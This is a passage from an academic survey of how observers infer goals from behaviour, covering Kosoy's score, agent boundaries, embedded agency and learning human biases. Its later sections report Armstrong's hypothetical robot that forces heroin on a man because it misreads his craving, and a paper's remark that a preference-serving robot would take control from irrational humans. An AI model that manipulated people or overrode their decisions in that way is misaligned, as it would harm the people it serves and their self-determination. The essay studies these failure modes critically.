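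An observer could also encode the behaviour in the beliefs it attributes to the system, as in the testing worlds of McGregor and colleagues. In Kosoy's original version, D(ζ) is the KL divergence between the universal prior and the system's prior, and it is infinite if the system rules out anything that the universal prior allows. So we can't describe a system as certain that it lives in a testing world, but we can describe it as almost certain. Suppose the twitching robot assigns 99.9% probability to a world that severely punishes any departure from its next million random twitches, and the rest to the universal prior. Only a policy that copies the twitches does as well, and the divergence is at most about 10 bits, so the robot scores close to a million. The version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* prevents this by penalising the description length of the machine that generates the prior.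 The penalty for describing the testing world is then about as large as the penalty for describing the twitches.

These steps avoid the simplicity result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which concerns the combined length of planner and reward. Kosoy subtracts the length of the goal from the length of the behaviour, so an observer gains nothing by moving behaviour into the goal. The theorem still holds, but Kosoy has added the assumption that people want what they are surprisingly good at getting, and behaviour alone can't establish that assumption.

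### Inferring what a person wants

Kosoy proposes inferring a system's values by fixing the prior and looking for the utility functions that give the highest or nearly highest scores. This should work well for the woman with the tremor. If she wanted her hand to shake, a very simple policy of shaking it constantly would serve her better than what she does. Getting a drink from a glass takes eyesight and coordination, and no simple policy would do it as well as she does, even with the tremor. The method helps less with the walker who set off for the café and ended up in the doughnut shop, since finding either place takes much the same knowledge of the streets.

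The goal of getting money can still score higher than the goal a person wants the money for. Suppose a woman earns money to restore old organs. The simplest policy that earns as much as she does might take 900 bits to describe, and the goal "get money" might take 20, for a score of 880. Her real goal takes 100 bits, so it scores higher only if the simplest policy that restores organs as well as she does takes more than 980. The skill of spending the money therefore has to add more than the 80 extra bits needed to describe her real goal.

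Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour may fit several utility functions equally well. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, the functions must agree near any given history, apart from their scale and an added constant. Readers found counterexamples. If the agent never takes a certain action, we can set the utility of everything that would follow that action to zero, and the same policy is still ideal. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture is false as stated, though she thinks some other version may be true. The ambiguity could matter when a robot acts on the agent's behalf, because the robot might have reason to take the actions the agent never took.

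Kosoy aims to produce behaviour that serves the utility function, so she doesn't need to recover it exactly. In what she calls *superimitation*, an imitator receives another agent's policy and pursues the same goals significantly better than that agent does. Most inverse reinforcement learning, she notes, aims only to match the demonstrator or to remove some noise, so superimitation is closer to what Christiano asked for.

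Kosoy herself points out a dilemma. An observer can presumably infer the utility function precisely only as g becomes infinite, but an agent with an infinite score is already optimal, so it cannot be improved. When g is finite, errors in the inferred goal may cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. The imitator therefore needs some advantage over the original. It could have extra actions or better senses, but Kosoy prefers to give it more computing power, so that it can think of plans the original would have missed.

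### Short programs that search

A good planner may be a very short program. For example, a program for the delivery robot could try every possible sequence of movements and pick the best one. Together with the goal and the beliefs, this program might take only 350 bits. The simplest policy that does as well is then 350 bits long instead of 1,000, and g falls from 700 to 50, although the robot delivers just as many parcels.

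A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised this objection in a more general form. An approximation to AIXI gets better as it searches further, and a few symbols can specify an astronomically long search. Some of the agents that pursue a goal most effectively may therefore have low scores. Kosoy called this an important point and replied that the version without limits on computing is only a toy model.

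Her more realistic version treats a policy as a program that builds a circuit, which then chooses the actions. The policy's complexity combines the length of the program with the time and memory needed to build the circuit and to run it. These two stages correspond roughly to training a system and using it once trained. The times enter as logarithms, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much complexity as n extra bits of program. If the exhaustive program tries 2⁹⁰⁰ sequences, its complexity rises from 350 to about 1,250, and the robot's score returns to 700, provided that the 1,000 bits already include the time its own policy takes.

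The observer still has to decide how much weight to give each resource. The own-behaviour pair is still excluded, because turning its reward function back into a policy takes little more time than evaluating the reward for each action.

### Calculating the score

Nobody can calculate the description-length version exactly, since no program can find the shortest description of every policy. An observer can lower the estimate of g by finding a simple policy that does as well as the system. Establishing a high g requires showing that no such policy exists, and there is no general method for that. The universal prior is also impossible to calculate. Kosoy hopes to replace it with a *frugal* prior, one rich enough to describe the real world but simple enough for a computer to plan with, and she lists finding one as an open problem. She also leaves open how much computation the resource-limited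 score would require.

The programming language matters less than it did for Legg and Hutter. Changing it changes the score by at most a constant that is the same for all policies, so a large enough score stays large in any language. But if that constant is 500 bits, the delivery robot's 700 may become 200 in another language, and a score of 300 may disappear. Kosoy accepts that any utility function assigned to a rock depends on such choices. She expects the inferred utility function to become stable only for systems with very high scores, but has not proved it.

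The score also depends on which rival policies the observer considers. In related versions, Kosoy measures skill by the probability that a randomly drawn policy would do as well. One reader worried that a person who takes enough actions would then seem to want only to act exactly like themselves. Suppose a person makes 2,000 choices between two options, and a 1,000-bit program describes their behaviour. If a rival policy is generated by tossing a coin for each choice, it matches the person with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Subtracting the goal's 1,000 bits from the 2,000 bits of skill gives the own-behaviour pair a score of 1,000. The version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* draws the rivals from a universal prior over policies, so a 1,000-bit policy has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the score returns to roughly zero.

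### People who are bad at getting what they want

The definition is least reliable for people who pursue their goals badly. Suppose an amateur investor wants to get rich, but trades so often that he earns less than he would by buying a single fund and keeping it. That very short policy does better than his, so the goal of getting rich scores close to zero, however much he wants it. A goal that his elaborate trading serves well, such as excitement, may score higher. If we infer the goal with the highest score, we could therefore conclude that he trades for excitement when he is trying to get rich.

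Kosoy responds to the objection that people are too irrational to have utility functions. She suspects that much of the research on irrational behaviour would not replicate. She also argues that people change their behaviour when they learn it is irrational, unless the mistake is too small to be worth the effort. She concludes from this that irrationality comes from limited computing power or information, from errors that would shrink as the agent became more capable, or from noise and other effects outside the person's reasoning, and is not a basic fact about what people want. If someone's preferences change over time, or seem to belong to several agents in one head, she would start with the simplest model and extend it only if necessary.

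This reply works for the investor, who may well buy the fund once somebody shows him the figures. It works much less well for the smoker who already understands the risks and wants to stop, but keeps smoking. He is skilled at getting cigarettes, since he earns the money, finds the shops and remembers when they close, but he has no success at quitting. To identify quitting as the smoker's goal, the observer needs an account of which parts of the smoker's behaviour come from outside his reasoning, and the score doesn't provide one.

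### Measuring intelligence before looking for goals

*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* separates skill from goals in a different order, starting with skill. It provisionally defines intelligence as the tendency to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, things such as energy that help with almost any final goal. A machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants staples would both try to harness the energy of stars, so they would score about the same. The observer then compares agents with the same design and the same intelligence, and checks whether different final goals can explain the remaining differences in their behaviour. The two machines differ mainly in what they eventually manufacture, which matches the difference in what they want.

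The post illustrates the method with an agent that can go left or right from a starting point and then stays where it is forever. The agent stores a value for each of the three places and always moves to the more valuable one. The values of left and right can be any numbers, but the value of the starting point must equal the larger of the two. An observer can therefore treat the values of left and right as the agent's utility function and derive the starting point's value from them. A mouse's brain may store values like these, learned from experience, without containing a utility function. Working out which values are free to vary is harder in larger worlds with loops and long chains of states.

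The method could correctly classify the man's repeated checking of his front door as a defect rather than a wish. The post describes an agent that sometimes digs a ditch and fills it in again. The digging uses up resources that could have served almost any goal, so it counts as a loss of intelligence. The same reasoning applies to the man's trips to the door. But making paperclips or pacing as a sentry also uses up resources, so the observer needs some further way to distinguish a useless habit from an unusual final goal.

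Some final goals also lower the score, however well the agent plans. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible will not collect much energy, and a very impatient agent will neglect to build up resources. The post accepts that this may make it hard to separate goals and intelligence completely.

In the discussion, one commenter proposed measuring intelligence by the range of goals a system could steer towards. The post's author found this close to right but asked whether a paperclip maximiser can steer towards a world without paperclips. Perhaps it can if its goal is a separate part that someone could replace, but an observer who sees only behaviour doesn't know whether such a part exists. Another commenter objected that collecting resources helps only in tasks with many steps, while a system can also show intelligence in a single answer. The author was mainly interested in longer tasks,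 but wanted any measure for single answers to capture the intelligence of a system that deliberately gets them wrong. Scoring such a system by accuracy would make it look stupid, although it may need to know the right answer to avoid it every time.

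## Where does the agent end and its surroundings begin?

Every definition so far applies to a policy, which an observer can write down only after someone has decided what counts as part of the agent. Moving this boundary can change what the agent seems to want, even if its behaviour stays the same.

### The trembling hand

Suppose we have many recordings of the woman with the tremor sitting in front of a glass of water. She reaches for it in 80% of them, and her hand shakes on nine reaches out of ten. Two observers apply the Boltzmann formula to these recordings, with β = 1.

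The first observer draws the line at the woman's skin, so everything her body does counts as an action. She leaves the glass alone 20% of the time, drinks with a shaking hand 72% of the time and drinks with a steady hand 8% of the time. If leaving the glass alone has a value of 0, the observer infers a value of ln(72/20), or 1.28, for drinking with a shaking hand and ln(8/20), or −0.92, for drinking with a steady hand. The observer concludes that the woman would rather not drink than drink with a steady hand.

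The second observer draws the line around her decision and treats her arm as part of her surroundings. She can now only reach or not reach, and reaching is worth ln(80/20), or 1.39. This is an average over shaky and steady drinks, so it does not show which she prefers. To find out, the observer has to change how often her hand shakes. Suppose a weighted cup cuts the shaking to one reach in ten, and she reaches for it on 95% of occasions. Reaching for this cup is worth ln(95/5), or 2.94. If x is the value of a shaky drink and y the value of a steady one, then

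0.9x + 0.1y = 1.39

0.1x + 0.9y = 2.94

The solution is about 1.2 for a shaky drink and 3.1 for a steady one, so she wants the water and would much rather drink it with a steady hand.

The first observer can explain the weighted cup too, but only by giving her different preferences for each cup.

| Value compared with going without | Line at the skin, ordinary glass | Line at the skin, weighted cup | Line around the decision, either cup |
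|---|---|---|---|
| Shaky drink | 1.28 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Steady drink | −0.92 | 2.84 | 3.1 |

The skin is an obvious place to draw the agent's boundary, but the tremor comes from inside it. *Parkinsonian Tremor as Unstable Feedback in a Physiologically Consistent Control Framework* (Kelley and Kauffman, 2024) investigates how changes in the brain's inhibitory signals could make a person's own motor control system unstable. If her tremor arises this way, we have to draw the boundary through her nervous system to make sense of her preferences.

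An observer can also draw the agent's boundary too narrowly. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) warns that a program might treat the hypothalamus, a small brain region involved in hunger and thirst, as the person and the rest of the brain as complicated noise. He thinks such a model could fit very well, depending on the kinds of noise it allows. If a woman skipped lunch to finish a letter, the program would then infer that she wanted lunch and that the rest of her brain kept her from eating it.

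### The thermostat and its heater

A thermostat set to 20°C turns a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. On a freezing night, the heater runs continuously, but the room stays at 15°C.

If the agent is the thermostat alone, its only actions are "on" and "off". It chose "on" all night, which is the best it could do if it wanted the room at 20°C. If the agent is the thermostat and heater together, its action is the amount of heat it gives out. An observer who believes it could have given out more will infer that it wanted the room at 15°C. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to know the heater's maximum power, which is a fact about part of the agent.

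Suppose somebody removes the heater. The thermostat still clicks on and off at 20°C, but its clicks no longer affect the room, so a desire for warmth can't explain them. An observer who still looks for a goal can only say that the thermostat wants to click, which is the own-behaviour pair again.

Engineers face the same choice when they build learning programs. They often shrink the images from a video game before passing them to the program that plays it. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that we can count the shrinking as part of the game or the player, and that the optimal values of actions generally depend on which we choose.

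His simplest example has two equally common situations and only one possible action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The program can't tell the situations apart and always predicts a reward of 0.5. If we count this limitation as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward, and the prediction is right on average. If we count it as part of the program, the prediction is wrong in both situations. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the first description but only −0.5 under the second, although the program actually averages 0.5 under both.

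Jiang fixes this with a theorem that refers to situations and actions only through the program's own predictions. An observer of people can't do the same, because people's predictions are hidden. Suppose a colour-blind man takes equal numbers of red and green tomatoes from a bowl. If the observer counts the man's eyes as part of the agent, the man seems not to care whether tomatoes are ripe. If the observer counts them as part of his surroundings, all the tomatoes look alike to him, and the observer can't tell from his choices whether he cares.

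### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a *reference frame*, a set of earlier choices about what to count. They start from four conditions, taken largely from a 2009 paper by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues. An agent must be an individual separate from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms, and adapt its actions in pursuit of them. They argue that we can't check any of these conditions without first choosing part of the frame.

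In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that someone is holding can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the line between actions and observations can also move as an agent gains control and understanding. For example, a beginner with a walking cane might focus on the cane, while an experienced user might focus on the pavement.

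The source of an action can be just as unclear. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, even though we could describe falling as something the wall does. A bird flapping its wings, by contrast, seems to be the source of its own movement. To make this distinction precise, Abel and colleagues use a causal test from Kenton and colleagues. The test's results depend on which variables the observer includes.

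It is too easy to attribute goals to things. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need a further principle to rule out these goals, such as Dennett's rule that attributing a goal to a system should help us predict what it does.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. A thermostat responds differently to a cold room and a warm one, so it adapts if we count changes in its behavior, but not if we count only changes in the rule it follows, which stays the same.

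If Abel and colleagues are right, we can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what a system wants only relative to a frame. An observer who is unsure of the frame could consider several and give each a probability, as Bayesian methods do with reward functions. But both observers of the woman with the tremor can fit her behaviour exactly, so they can't work out from the recordings alone who drew the line in the right place, and would have to rely on their prior beliefs about frames.

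Their argument is philosophical. They offer no formal definition of a frame and no proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They also call the choices arbitrary, but that does not follow from our having to make them. In physics, an object's speed depends on the frame of reference, but we can convert it from one frame to another if we know how the frames move relative to each other. Nobody has a similar rule for converting what an agent wants in one frame into what it wants in another. Even without such a rule, some frames may be better than others for a given purpose.

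### Are some boundaries better than others?

Agents may share a real structure that an observer could find. *Agent*, a page describing a research group's model of agents, lists five parts that the group believes are all essential: a boundary, channels for input and output, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism that uses the model and the values to choose actions. If the group is right, we could look inside a system for its values and its model of the world, and draw the boundary around them. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also recommends studying mechanisms, because behaviour can mislead us about them, but acknowledges that boundaries are often fuzzy, especially when one system sits inside another.

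The forum post *Agency is not a natural kind* is more sceptical. It describes people as "hierarchically ordered biological processes in a trench coat" and agency as a construct that helps us make sense of them. It compares agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit thought that questions about whether someone is still the same person are really questions about other facts, which "same person" summarises well enough in ordinary cases. One reader replied that evolution makes agency a fairly natural concept, especially for organisms that can move, sense and handle things. Another thought the concept was as legitimate as many others in biology. The author agreed that it is useful, but worried that we might apply it to systems it does not fit.

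Another reason to look for boundaries in the systems themselves is that observers are agents too. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), if a system's boundary exists only because an outside agent defined it, that agent's boundary needs another agent to define it, and so on without end. A system that sets its own boundary would avoid this regress. A living cell, which builds and repairs its own membrane, seems to be an example.

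But a real boundary may still be the wrong one for inferring preferences. The woman's skin is as real a boundary as a cell's membrane, yet treating it as the edge of the agent led to the conclusion that she would rather go thirsty than drink with a steady hand.

A better reason to draw the line around her decision is that one pair of values then explains her behaviour with both cups, while the other line needs a new pair for each cup. The observer can also use how much her hand shakes when she holds a third cup to predict how often she will reach for it. The experiment with the lid on her glass supports the same line, although giving in to the doughnut shop still counts as a decision under such experiments.

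### Agents made of parts

Even if we find a good boundary, an agent may act on what is inside it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is playing real life, and is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined inputs or outputs. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is also made of the same kind of material as everything else, so she can think about her own workings and alter them.

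Inverse reinforcement learning usually models people as agents like Alexei. An observer who counts the woman's arm as part of her surroundings can easily model her taking medicine for her tremor, because the medicine changes her surroundings. But if the man who keeps checking his front door has therapy, he changes the planner that produces his choices, and the standard model has no action for that.

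*Embedded Agency* also shows how being part of the world can lead an agent to behave in ways that an observer would misread. Suppose a program can take a $5 note or a $10 note and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and searches for proofs about what would happen if it took each note. If it proves that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

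The program takes the $5 if it searches for long enough. Once it has taken the $5, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is always true. Löb's theorem implies that the program can prove this statement before it chooses, and the proof leads it to take the $5. An observer who assumes that the program chooses well will infer that it prefers $5 to $10.

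The parts of an agent may have different goals even when each part works well. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants to save the world and creates a subsystem whose only aim is to make money. An observer who treats the subsystem as the agent will infer a desire for money, while one who treats the whole system as the agent may infer either goal, depending on how much control the subsystem has gained.

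### One person at different times

The observer also has to decide how long an agent lasts. Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the usual picture of an agent in an environment is powerful and works well for designing a robot vacuum cleaner. His main objection is that it treats the agent's policy as fixed. People change as they grow up, and their own actions change them too. Someone who puts off a tax return may expect doing it next month to be just as easy, but procrastinating makes a person more likely to procrastinate again.

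An observer who assumes that values never change will misread a child growing up, or an adult whose life has changed. But if the observer assumes that values can change freely at every step, they can explain any behaviour, because each action could be what the person wanted at that moment. Flint accepts that a limit on how quickly values change might help, as in the version of Orseau and colleagues' method where an agent occasionally switches goals. He would prefer to find a way of understanding such systems that doesn't start from agents.

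*Humans are not agents*, a short post by Armstrong, gives an example in which a person's preferences conflict without changing. A man does not want to live beyond a hundred, but every year, for as long as he lives, he will want to live until the next. An observer who watches his yearly choices will infer that he wants to live forever, while one who asks about his long-term plans will infer that he wants to die by a hundred.

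The man may not have decided which preference should win, so asking him may not settle the question. In Armstrong's story, he is about to meet one of two philosophers. Professor Long will persuade him to follow his long-term preferences, and Paul Kurtz will persuade him to follow his short-term ones. Whichever he meets first will convince him permanently. If a machine that is trying to serve his preferences also schedules his meetings, it determines what those preferences will be, and it can't work out from his present wishes which meeting to arrange.

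A reader objected to Armstrong's wider claim that people are not agents, because textbooks describe agents as working towards goals without requiring the goals to be permanent. The older definitions quoted in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) don't require permanent goals either. One describes an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals, and another as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Armstrong replied that by "agent" he meant something that maximises one clear utility function and is, in practice, separate from the rest of the universe. The man can therefore be an agent in the ordinary sense, but an observer cannot use the ordinary definition to decide which of his preferences to serve.

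### An observer who changes the person

The machine that keeps the man's diary both observes him and is part of his surroundings. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies such situations as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what the reward is. The best strategies can involve the person teaching and the robot learning actively.

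In *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*, Armstrong worked out how such a robot could go wrong. The robot can force heroin on a man or leave him alone. If it forces heroin on him, he will desperately seek more, and if it doesn't, he will mildly avoid the drug. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.45 to the man mildly disliking heroin and 0.45 to him strongly disliking it. The remaining 0.1 covers other possibilities, including that he strongly likes heroin if someone forces it on him and mildly dislikes it otherwise. The robot scores 1 for following a mild preference and 2 for following a strong one, or −1 and −2 for going against them.

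The robot then learns exactly how the man would react in each case. If it assumes that people always act on their preferences, only the conditional preference fits what it has learned. If it assumes that forced heroin makes anyone seek more, it can't infer his preferences from his craving, but his avoidance when left alone still suggests that he dislikes the drug.

| The robot's situation | Expected value of forcing heroin | Expected value of leaving him alone |
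|---|---|---|
| Before it learns his reactions | at most −1.15 | at least 1.15 |
| Afterwards, if it assumes he always acts on his preferences | 2 | 1 |
| Afterwards, if it assumes that forced heroin overrides his preferences | at most −0.45 | 1 |

The robot in the second row predicts his behaviour perfectly but still forces heroin on him. Its behavioural model is wrong, so more knowledge about him makes its decision worse.

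Several critics doubted that a cooperative robot would behave like this. One gave an example in which the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the man likes heroin, and expects him to report his preference correctly 80% of the time whether or not he has taken any. If heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, giving it to him has an expected value of −1. The robot would learn just as much without giving him heroin, so it leaves him alone. Armstrong replied that this robot is wrong about how the man would react to heroin. Once it learns the truth, it can again use a conditional preference to explain his behaviour as rational.

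Christiano argued that the robot has no reason to manipulate what the man says if its model treats his preferences as fixed before it acts. Shah made a similar point in reply to a later post by Armstrong, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. But in the heroin example, the robot's model implies that it is giving the man what he has always wanted in those circumstances, not manipulating him. Shah agreed that it would be strange and probably unsafe to consider every possible reward function while assuming that people are rational.

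We can't forbid conditional preferences, because people have them. They want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. We also can't forbid the robot to change anyone's tastes. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* describes someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after trying them a few times. Most of us would let a robot gently persuade this person to try one, but would not let it force heroin on anybody. The robot could ignore how people react to things forced on them without their consent, but someone would then have to define force and consent.

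One reader doubted that the man was being irrational. If a drug did nothing except relieve its own terrible withdrawal symptoms, it would make sense to refuse the first dose but, after being forced to take it, to want a second. Another reader thought that heroin in effect replaces the man with someone who has a different utility function. Armstrong answered that this account predicts the same behaviour as the one with a single conditional preference. Watching the man therefore can't show whether the robot has satisfied his preferences or replaced him with someone easier to satisfy.

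## What has to be known besides the behaviour?

### Normative assumptions

An observer can conclude that forced heroin overrides a man's preferences only by believing something about people that watching him can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions* in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Some are about which reward functions are likely, for example that few people want to be in pain. Others are about what counts as roughly rational, for example that a craving produced by a forced dose doesn't show what someone wants.

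Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for these assumptions to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. In statistical terms, the observer needs the assumptions to calculate how probable the man's behaviour is under a given reward function. This calculation averages over planners, so the observer must first decide how likely each planner is.

Suppose an observer believes, before watching the man who paces between his desk and his front door, that compulsive checking is 50 times as common as a wish to pace. Both explanations predict every trip, so watching him never changes these odds. The observer will conclude that the man is probably checking, but only because of the initial assumption, which watching can't correct. An observer who applied the same odds to the pacing sentry would wrongly conclude that he is ill.

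People judge one another's preferences all the time, and their judgements often agree. Since the impossibility theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. People also have evidence from their own experience of wanting a drink and spilling it, but they can use it to understand the woman with the tremor only if they assume that she resembles them.

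The paper leaves the search for a minimal set of assumptions to later work. It also warns that a formal definition of a "reasonable" explanation would probably already solve the problem.

Even the correct reward function would not settle what a robot may do with it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann define *overriding* someone's reward function as putting them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that function. A manipulative advert is a mild case. The definition has no neutral starting point, so a robot also overrides the man's preferences if it could cure him of his checking and doesn't. The robot could serve those preferences better by taking over his decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a robot that best served people's preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". They add that their formalism does not yet capture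 self-determination, so someone would have to add an assumption about its value.

### The principle of charity

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked how anyone could come to understand a language they knew nothing about. In essays from the 1970s on *radical interpretation*, Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who can observe only which sentences the speakers accept as true, and in what circumstances. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter has to infer two unknowns from one kind of evidence, just as an observer has to infer a planner and a reward function from a policy.

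Suppose the speakers accept a certain sentence whenever it rains. The sentence may mean that it is raining, or that the sun is shining if the speakers are always wrong about the weather. Davidson's *principle of charity* excludes the second reading by requiring the interpreter to assume that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. He thought that interpreters must assume this because they could not begin interpreting otherwise.

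David Lewis extended charity to desires in a 1974 paper, also on radical interpretation. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Under Lewis's version of charity, Karl should believe and want roughly what we would in his place. A separate *rationalisation principle* requires his beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis expected the objection that what Karl ought to want is only our opinion, and answered by asking whether we would rather use someone else's opinion.

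Together, these principles exclude the degenerate pairs for the woman with the tremor. Under the indifferent pair, she has no reason to reach for the glass. Under the own-behaviour pair, she wants to make exactly these movements, which few of us would want in her place. Under a reversed pair, her desires are reasons against everything she does.

Charity can also make people seem too accurate. Suppose Paul has just arrived at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man he is looking at is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only guest with a real martini is out in the garden, where Paul has not been, and he is a philosopher. Charity favours taking Paul to mean the man in the garden, because that would make him right. Richard Grandy, who devised this example in 1973, proposed a *principle of humanity* instead, on which we should attribute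 to people the mistakes we would have made in their position. On this principle, we can say that the man who goes to the study for a sandwich that is really in the kitchen is mistaken about where it is.

Other mistakes are harder to allow for. Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett objected in 1983 that a strong principle of charity would keep us from recognising errors of reasoning that psychologists had found in experiments. Unusual wants are also hard to recognise. An observer who hates cold water may decide that a winter swimmer can't really want to swim. Any principle that relies on people resembling the observer works worst on those who differ most from the observer.

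Charity also does not guarantee a single answer. Davidson accepted that several interpretations might fit equally well. Lewis wrote that if anyone found two perfect solutions that differed in substance, this would only prove that we had not yet found all the constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly treat their own theorem as a reason to look for more assumptions.

### Learning errors from tasks with known goals

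An observer sometimes knows a person's goal quite precisely. For example, someone who enters a chess tournament is presumably trying to win. The observer can learn from such tasks what mistakes the person makes, and then use that knowledge to infer the person's goal where it is unknown.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tests this idea. It describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes can easily explain this, but one who assumes hyperbolic discounting instead may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A program that acted on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

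One method uses a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. If the rewards are known, the observer can adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour. The observer can instead keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards if the network is already trained.

Shah and colleagues assume throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This does not exclude the reversed pair, which can also plan in the same way everywhere, so each of their algorithms adds something:

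- Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks and then searches for the rewards in the others.
- Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, makes a first estimate of the rewards, and then adjusts network and rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. The demonstrators were an optimal agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, an agent that looked only a few steps ahead, and two agents that overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would go as intended. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve demonstrators. Every algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, and Algorithm 1 was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The team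 then ran a perfect planner on the inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward it collected.

Learning the demonstrators' errors worked better than assuming a standard model of those errors. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, Algorithm 1 achieved 89.5% of the maximum and Algorithm 2 achieved 86.4%. The same network achieved 79.7% when the team trained it on a Boltzmann-rational agent and left it unchanged, and 67.0% when they trained it on an optimal agent.

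Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this benefit is small compared with the loss from using a neural network to plan. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm achieved 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1. The exact planner also did better on average across the six demonstrators without noise (about 96%, compared with 87%), but much worse across the six noisy ones (about 48%, compared with 92%). It was accurate despite every bias in the test, but not when its assumption about randomness was wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work for biased demonstrators because the observer can tell which square is best as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches it. A bias that kept people away from what they wanted would do more harm.

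The team also checked how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator.

| Method | True reward obtained | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted the demonstrator's moves most accurately inferred nearly worthless rewards, while the least accurate one inferred the best rewards. Several moves are often equally good, so a method can identify the goal and still guess the wrong move. Even so, Christiano's argument would lead us to expect the result in the last row. Nearly all the useful information about the rewards came from assuming that the demonstrator was close to optimal. A network that assumed optimality and learned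 nothing from the demonstrator's errors achieved 87.3%.

Shah and colleagues did not test real people, and they call it a very strong assumption that someone has the same bias across many tasks. People have rules of thumb for particular kinds of problem, so a woman's mistakes at chess may reveal little about her mistakes with a pension. They expect that observers will need a compromise between learning errors from data and relying on known biases, at least for the foreseeable future.

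Once an observer knows how someone errs, the errors can be useful evidence. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards on offer, so the move reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

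*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) deals with one source of error: people's mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. Suppose a woman hires a van with weaker brakes than her own car's, and keeps stopping two metres past the line at junctions. If the observer knows that she wants to stop at the line, her behaviour shows that she expects the van to stop two metres sooner than it does. When she later brakes from a similar speed to park in an empty yard, the observer can subtract the two metres to find where she meant to stop. Without having seen her at the junctions, the observer could just as easily infer that she meant to stop where she did. The correction stops being valid once she gets used to the brakes.

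### How people interpret failed plans

People can often recognise someone's goal even when the plan fails. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, note that even 18-month-old children seem to allow for mistakes when they work out what someone is trying to do and offer help. In their model, an agent can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, plan too few steps ahead, or carry out an action it did not intend. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys probably took that step unintentionally, while someone who turns back at the bus stop probably failed to plan.

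In one experiment, participants watched 16 animations of an agent moving through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. The animations paused at chosen moments so that participants could select the gem or gems the agent most likely wanted. They earned more for putting a higher probability on the right gem. The team recruited 20 people and analysed the answers of 18.

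In one animation, the agent wants a red gem behind two doors. It uses a key on the nearer door without first collecting the other two keys, and gets stuck at the second. Participants identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the nearer door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. A Boltzmann model shifted towards the yellow gem, because after the mistake that was the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

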